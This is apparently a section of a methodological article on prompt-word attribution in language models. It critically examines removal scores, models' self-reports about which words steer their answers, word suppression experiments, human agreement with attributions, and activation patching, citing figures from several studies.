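A word can score close to zero because it specifies something the model already does by default. A tester can check this by deleting the whole instruction and, separately, by replacing the word with a contrasting one. If the model replies in English with no instruction but switches to French when told to, English is its default and it can follow a request about language. The low score of "in English" therefore doesn't mean that the model ignores such requests.

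In *Did You Read the Instructions?*, Yin, Vig and colleagues (2023) examined much longer instructions, the task definitions in the Super-Natural Instructions collection. They sorted the text of every definition into eight kinds of content, such as input descriptions, output descriptions and lists of permitted labels. Additional details about inputs and outputs made up 44% of the tokens. They then removed each kind of content in turn, retrained three models without it and tested them on new tasks. The table gives the models' Rouge-L scores, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches that of a reference answer, with a maximum of 100.

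| Task definition | BART-Large | T5-Large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 40.17 | 47.55 | 53.63 |
| Without additional details | 39.81 | 48.04 | 52.16 |
| Words in random order | 39.73 | 45.25 | 48.57 |
| Without label information | 36.99 | 43.58 | 43.85 |
| No definition | 38.63 | 43.56 | 44.26 |

Removing the additional details lowered the score of the largest model, T5-XL, by about 1.5 points and barely changed the scores of the other two. Removing the label information lowered T5-XL's score about as much as removing the whole definition.

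The retrained models had learned to work without the missing text, so these figures don't show how an already trained model would respond if that text were removed. The prompts also contained two worked examples, which can show a model what kind of answer to give. With those examples and no definition, T5-XL still scored 44.26. All three models are old and small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

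A second experiment was closer to a removal test. Yin and colleagues trained the models on complete definitions, then deleted phrases one after another, keeping each deletion if performance on 100 examples didn't fall. On 100 other examples per task, T5-XL's average score rose from 50.3 to 53.1 with only 41% of the text left. The prompt apparently still included the two worked examples.

The researchers conclude that the models rely on parts of a definition and ignore the rest. But some of the deleted text may have described what a model would have done anyway. The results for label lists fit this explanation. Removing the list changed performance by only 0.12 points when a task's labels had appeared in training, but lowered it by 15.85 points when the labels were new. The small change for familiar labels therefore doesn't mean the models can't read a list.

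*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that leaving individual requirements out of prompts lowered performance by 22.6% on average, but the models still met 41.1% of the omitted requirements with at least 98% accuracy. For requirements from existing developer prompts, the share was 65.2%. Many sentences in real system prompts may therefore have removal scores close to zero because they ask for what the model does anyway. The models met just 22.9% of omitted requirements that apply only under certain conditions.

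Default behaviour can also change when a company updates its model. In the same study, performance on unstated requirements got worse across updates almost twice as often, or by almost twice as much, as performance on stated ones. If a developer deletes a sentence because it scored zero, the next version may perform worse without it, so the score is a poor guide to what is safe to cut permanently.

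"Think step by step" is probably the clearest case of an instruction to do something that models now do by default. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) attributes the change to training data full of worked solutions, which lead models to write out their steps without being asked. Even small models often begin their replies with phrases such as "Let's break this down into steps", according to *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025).

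It is hard to find a fair baseline for the phrase "step by step" because a model may write out its reasoning without it. Ariel and colleagues checked 20 published comparisons between step-by-step prompting and direct answers. In 16 of them, nothing prevented the model from writing out its reasoning in the "direct" condition. Forcing models to answer directly, instead of asking them to, changed which model gained more from the phrase in about one in five pairs. A removal score for "step by step" measures the phrase's effect beyond the model's default behavior, and is weak evidence of how much the model gains from reasoning in writing.

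The output can depend on the phrase even when the phrase makes it worse. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists, describes research in which step-by-step prompts significantly lowered reasoning models' performance on tasks from cognitive psychology, with a smaller drop for other models.

### Influential words that models call irrelevant

A high score can also mislead, because a word can change a reply without being a good reason for it. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, looked for such words using four open models, two from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 series and two from Google's Gemma 3 series. They took questions from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MMLU (academic subjects).

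They used two leave-one-out measures. One applies to words that the model has already written in its reasoning. Let *P* be the model's probabilities for the next token, and *P*₋ₖ the same probabilities after deleting the word *k* places back. The researchers compare them using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, P_{-k}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{KL}(P_{-k} \,\|\, M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + P_{-k})$$

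A word counts as a "pivot word" if deleting it changes which token is most likely, and the token the model actually wrote was the most likely one before or after the deletion. In one example, Qwen-3.5-4B was about to write "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier lowered that to 8.5%, and "significant" became the most likely word at 12.1%. The two words had similar probabilities, so a modest shift was enough to change which was more likely. Such a change doesn't always alter the meaning of the reply.

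The other measure applies to words in the prompt. Let *L* be the average log-probability per token of the model's saved reply under the full prompt, and *L*₋ₖ the same average without word *k*. The word's influence is

$$\Delta_k = \left| L_{-k} - L \right|$$

The researchers examined words with an influence of at least 0.1. An influence of 0.1 changes the probability of a typical token by about 10%, but it makes a 200-token reply nearly 500 million times more or less probable. Because the measure is an absolute difference, it doesn't show whether the word made the reply more or less likely.

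Jiang and colleagues then asked each model about its own influential words. For a pivot word, the question was whether deleting it would change the next word. Depending on the dataset, the Qwen models wrongly answered "no" for 31.3% to 79.7% of pivot words, and the Gemma models for 10.7% to 46.4%. For influential prompt words, the shares that each model called irrelevant were as follows, with the number of words in brackets:

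| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 30.0% (293) | 68.0% (269) | 46.0% (137) |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 38.5% (174) | 18.0% (50) | 25.0% (8) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7% (102) | 26.5% (226) | 41.2% (119) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.1% (158) | 19.8% (308) | 9.1% (154) |

The rates usually fell when the researchers considered only words with more influence. When they raised the threshold from 0.1 to 0.3, the rate for Gemma-3-27B on TruthfulQA dropped from 19.8% to 1.4%, but the rate for Qwen-3.5-9B on GSM8K rose from 38.5% to 43.5%.

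The researchers describe these results as a contradiction between models' behavior and their reports about it. This is fair for pivot words, because the question was about the same deletion the researchers had measured. But for prompt words, the question was whether the reply used the word's "value, quantity, or specific meaning", which is closer to asking whether the word was a good reason for the reply. A model can therefore correctly answer "no" about a word whose deletion changes the reply.

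The question about prompt words was also leading. It included guidance that numbers are almost always relevant and that common words are almost always filler, with "the", "and", "let" and "step" among the examples of filler. The last two are part of "Let's think step by step", so a model following this guidance would label much of that instruction as filler regardless of its effect. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the bias but did not test a neutral version. The published question about pivot words contains no such guidance.

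Of 150 pivot words that Qwen-3.5-4B had called irrelevant, 50 from each dataset, human readers judged 87% superfluous to the reasoning step. The readers were three of the paper's co-authors, and each labelled a different 50 words, so this check doesn't measure how far they would have agreed with one another. The result supports the claim that irrelevant words can influence a model, but it doesn't show how often irrelevant words in an instruction do so, because all 150 words came from the model's own reasoning.

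### What happened when researchers suppressed those words

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether reducing the influence of such words would improve accuracy. They ranked each prompt's words by influence and asked the model about them in that order until it labeled one irrelevant. They then set that word's stored values to zero in every layer and had the model answer again. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in percent.

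| Suppressed word | Qwen-3.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 86.5 |
| Most influential | 44.2 | 67.9 |
| Random candidate | 73.5 | 84.2 |
| Most influential that the model called relevant | 71.7 | 82.0 |
| Most influential that the model called irrelevant | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| Least influential that the model called irrelevant | 74.5 | 86.1 |

Suppressing the most influential word lowered Qwen-3.5-4B's accuracy by 28.1 points, while suppressing the most influential word that the model had called irrelevant raised it by 8.9. On the questions where the researchers intervened, 13.5% of answers went from wrong to right and 4.6% from right to wrong. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy rose by 3.9 points for Qwen-3.5-4B and by 1.1 to 1.5 points for the other three models.

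Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap between 44.2% and 81.2% mainly to the model's judgements, but their figures suggest another cause. On any question, the most influential word is one that the model labelled either relevant or irrelevant. If all the tests used the same set of candidate words, suppressing the most influential word could give a wrong answer only where at least one of the two tests based on the model's judgements also did. Those tests had error rates of 28.3% and 18.8%, so the error rate for the most influential word could be at most 47.1%, but it was 55.8%. For Gemma-3-12B, the error rate was 32.1%, which also exceeds the maximum of 30.2% calculated in the same way.

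The tests must therefore have differed in some other way. The paper mentions a "numeric guard", which apparently prevents the method from suppressing numbers. If the guard was off when the researchers suppressed the most influential word, much of the damage came from removing numbers that the calculation needed. A rule against suppressing numbers would then explain part of the gap, without any judgement by the model. The comparison with the 72.3% baseline doesn't have this problem.

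Chance may also have enlarged the gain. When the researchers drew five random replies to each of 300 GSM8K questions, Qwen-3.5-4B averaged 74.1% without suppression and 79.6% with it, a gain of 5.5 points instead of 8.9. Suppressing even the least influential of the words the model called irrelevant raised its accuracy by 2.2 points, so part of the improvement may not depend on finding the right word.

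The researchers scored every word of the prompt, including the question, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of instructions. Most of the suppressed words were connectives, pronouns and similar words, but some came from the instructions. "Sentences", "at", "then" and "final" from the instruction template came up so often that the researchers left them out of their word clouds. For Gemma-3-27B, the suppressed words included "think", "reason" and "short". If the instruction limited the length of replies, suppressing "sentences" or "short" could have improved accuracy by letting the model write out more steps. Those words would then have been affecting replies as intended, even though the model labeled them irrelevant. Comparing reply lengths before and after suppression would show whether this happened.

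Suppressing a word also differs from deleting it, because the word keeps its position and the representations of later tokens may already contain information from it. The accuracy gains show that the word's remaining influence was sometimes harmful. Jiang and colleagues point out that these gains don't prove the word's meaning was irrelevant.

### Asking people which words matter

Researchers can compare removal scores with the words people expect to matter. For the ZIP paper, Gohari Sadr and colleagues asked 15 people proficient in English to choose up to three words in each instruction as the most important for solving a task. They measured agreement between participants with the Jaccard index, which is the number of words two people both chose divided by the number that either of them chose. Two people who each choose three words and share two of them score 2/4, or 0.5.

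The average was 0.47, which the researchers call moderate agreement. How far this exceeds chance depends on the length of the instruction. Two people who each pick three words at random from a ten-word instruction would average about 0.20. For the three-word instruction "Let's think step-by-step", random choices would average about 0.43 if every possible selection were equally likely. The average therefore seems well above chance for long instructions, but it doesn't show that people agree about the shortest one.

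The figure of 0.47 describes agreement among the participants. In a separate comparison with the models, the researchers compared how often people chose each word of "Let's think step-by-step" with how often it was significantly important across tasks. GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo were closer to people's choices than Mixtral and Llama 2 were. "Step-by-step" ranked high for both people and models, and "Let's" ranked low. But three words can be ranked in only six ways, so a random ranking would match people's order one time in six.

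Even strong agreement with people's choices wouldn't prove a score right. Herrewijnen and colleagues distinguish an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how convincing it seems to people or how well it fits human reasoning. A method that gave high scores to content words and low scores to words like "the" might agree well with people without measuring anything about the model. People also differ in what they consider a good explanation, so averaging their choices can hide several reasonable views.

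### Asking models which words matter

Zeng and colleagues tested whether models can predict the effects of changes to their own prompts. In one task, another model divided a prompt into three parts. The researchers removed each part in turn and recorded how often the answer changed. They then showed the tested model the full prompt and asked which part's removal would change its answer most often. The parts were phrases or pieces of information, so the task doesn't measure whether a model can predict the effect of removing a single word.

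Six models, each tested on 100 examples, scored an average of 0.812 out of 1 on this task. They included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Rewording the question changed the average only slightly, to between 0.787 and 0.820.

Counting ties as correct inflates these scores. By default, the benchmark collects one reply for each version of a prompt, so removing a part either changes the answer or doesn't. If no removal changes it, all three parts tie and any choice counts as correct. If this happened on 60% of prompts and the rest had a single correct part, random guessing would score 0.60 + 0.40 × 1/3, or about 0.73.

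To allow for this, Zeng and colleagues also report how far a model beats a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer. DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of 18 models, beat such rules by only 0.147 on average across nine kinds of questions about its own behaviour. Models' answers about how they respond to changes in a prompt are therefore somewhat informative, but not accurate enough to replace running the test.

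One mistake by Claude Opus 4.7 shows how the three meanings of "use" can separate. The prompt asked how many hours two people need for a 360-piece puzzle if one places 4 pieces a minute and the other half as many. It also told the model to give a smaller answer than the calculation suggested. The model answered 1, the correct number, in all five replies. The results for each removal were:

| Removed part | Answers | Share changed |
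|---|---|---|
| Size of the puzzle and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Request for an answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Request for a smaller answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

When asked which part mattered most, the model named the request for a smaller answer, which none of its five original replies had followed. The puzzle's size and the working speeds are the best reasons for the answer, yet removing them usually left the answer unchanged, because the model could then only guess and its usual guess was right. A tester who looked only at the removal scores would conclude that the arithmetic hardly mattered.

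A model's correct report about itself may also come from general knowledge about how language models respond to prompts, rather than special access to its own workings. Zeng and colleagues trained models to answer such questions and then had them predict the behaviour of other models. A Qwen model sometimes predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model did, although one pair of models showed an advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

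A person's or model's report about a word may disagree with the word's removal score because the score is noisy, the report is wrong, or the two measure different things. A tester can reduce noise by repeating the measurements, and can reduce the mismatch by asking about exactly what the test measures, for example, "If this word were missing, would your answer change?" Any remaining disagreement shows that the person or model mispredicted the effect of deleting the word. It doesn't show that the model is hiding its reasons, that the word is a bad reason for the answer, or that the model made no internal use of the word.

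### Testing internal use in open models

A claim about internal use requires measurements inside the model. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) describes one such method, activation patching. The researchers take two prompts that differ only in the instruction. They run both through the model and save the internal state at every token. They then run one prompt, the base *B*, again while copying in states from the other, the source *S*. At layer *ℓ* and token *i*, the new state is

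$$\tilde{h}_i^{(\ell)} = \begin{cases} h_i^{(\ell)}(S) & \text{if token } i \text{ is one of the patched tokens} \\ h_i^{(\ell)}(B) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

After researchers copy the states at the key words from the source prompt, the model completes its computation. If this copying is enough to switch the answer to the one the source instruction asks for, those states carry information that the model uses. As a control, the researchers patch the same number of tokens in a part of the text that is identical in both prompts. A switch there would suggest that the patching itself, or the position of the tokens, had caused the change.

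For example, a tester could replace the state at "fully" in "Answer fully" with the state at "briefly" in "Answer briefly". If the replies become shorter, information stored at "briefly" affects their length. Repeating the test at every layer would show where in the network that information matters. The tester could also copy in the opposite direction, since Mueller advises testing both adding and removing a cause.

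Patching a single word could miss information that has already moved elsewhere. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) traced the strongest attention links from instructions to later tokens in OLMo 1B, a small open model. The results suggest that the model relies more on a representation of the whole instruction, formed at its end, than on the separate words. A tester should therefore patch the end of the instruction too. Checking whether information affected the reply requires a change such as patching, because attention links show only where the information could have moved.

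Internal measurements can also separate a word's effect on the computation from its effect on the output. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) breaks the change in a model's output after a deletion into factors:

$$\Delta \ell = \|\Delta z\| \, \|v\| \, \cos(\Delta z, v)$$

Here Δ*z* is the change in the model's internal representation when a word is deleted, and *v* is the direction in which a change affects the measured output. If Δ*z* is at right angles to *v*, the cosine is zero and the output stays the same, however large Δ*z* is. The word then has a removal score of zero even though deleting it changed the computation.

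These methods need open models, and a result from an open model may not apply to a closed one. When the same study compared the effects of deletions across models, the median agreement between two models was 0.451 for deleted sentences and 0.168 for deleted words, where 1 is perfect agreement. Finding that an open model uses "briefly" internally is therefore little evidence that a closed model does too.
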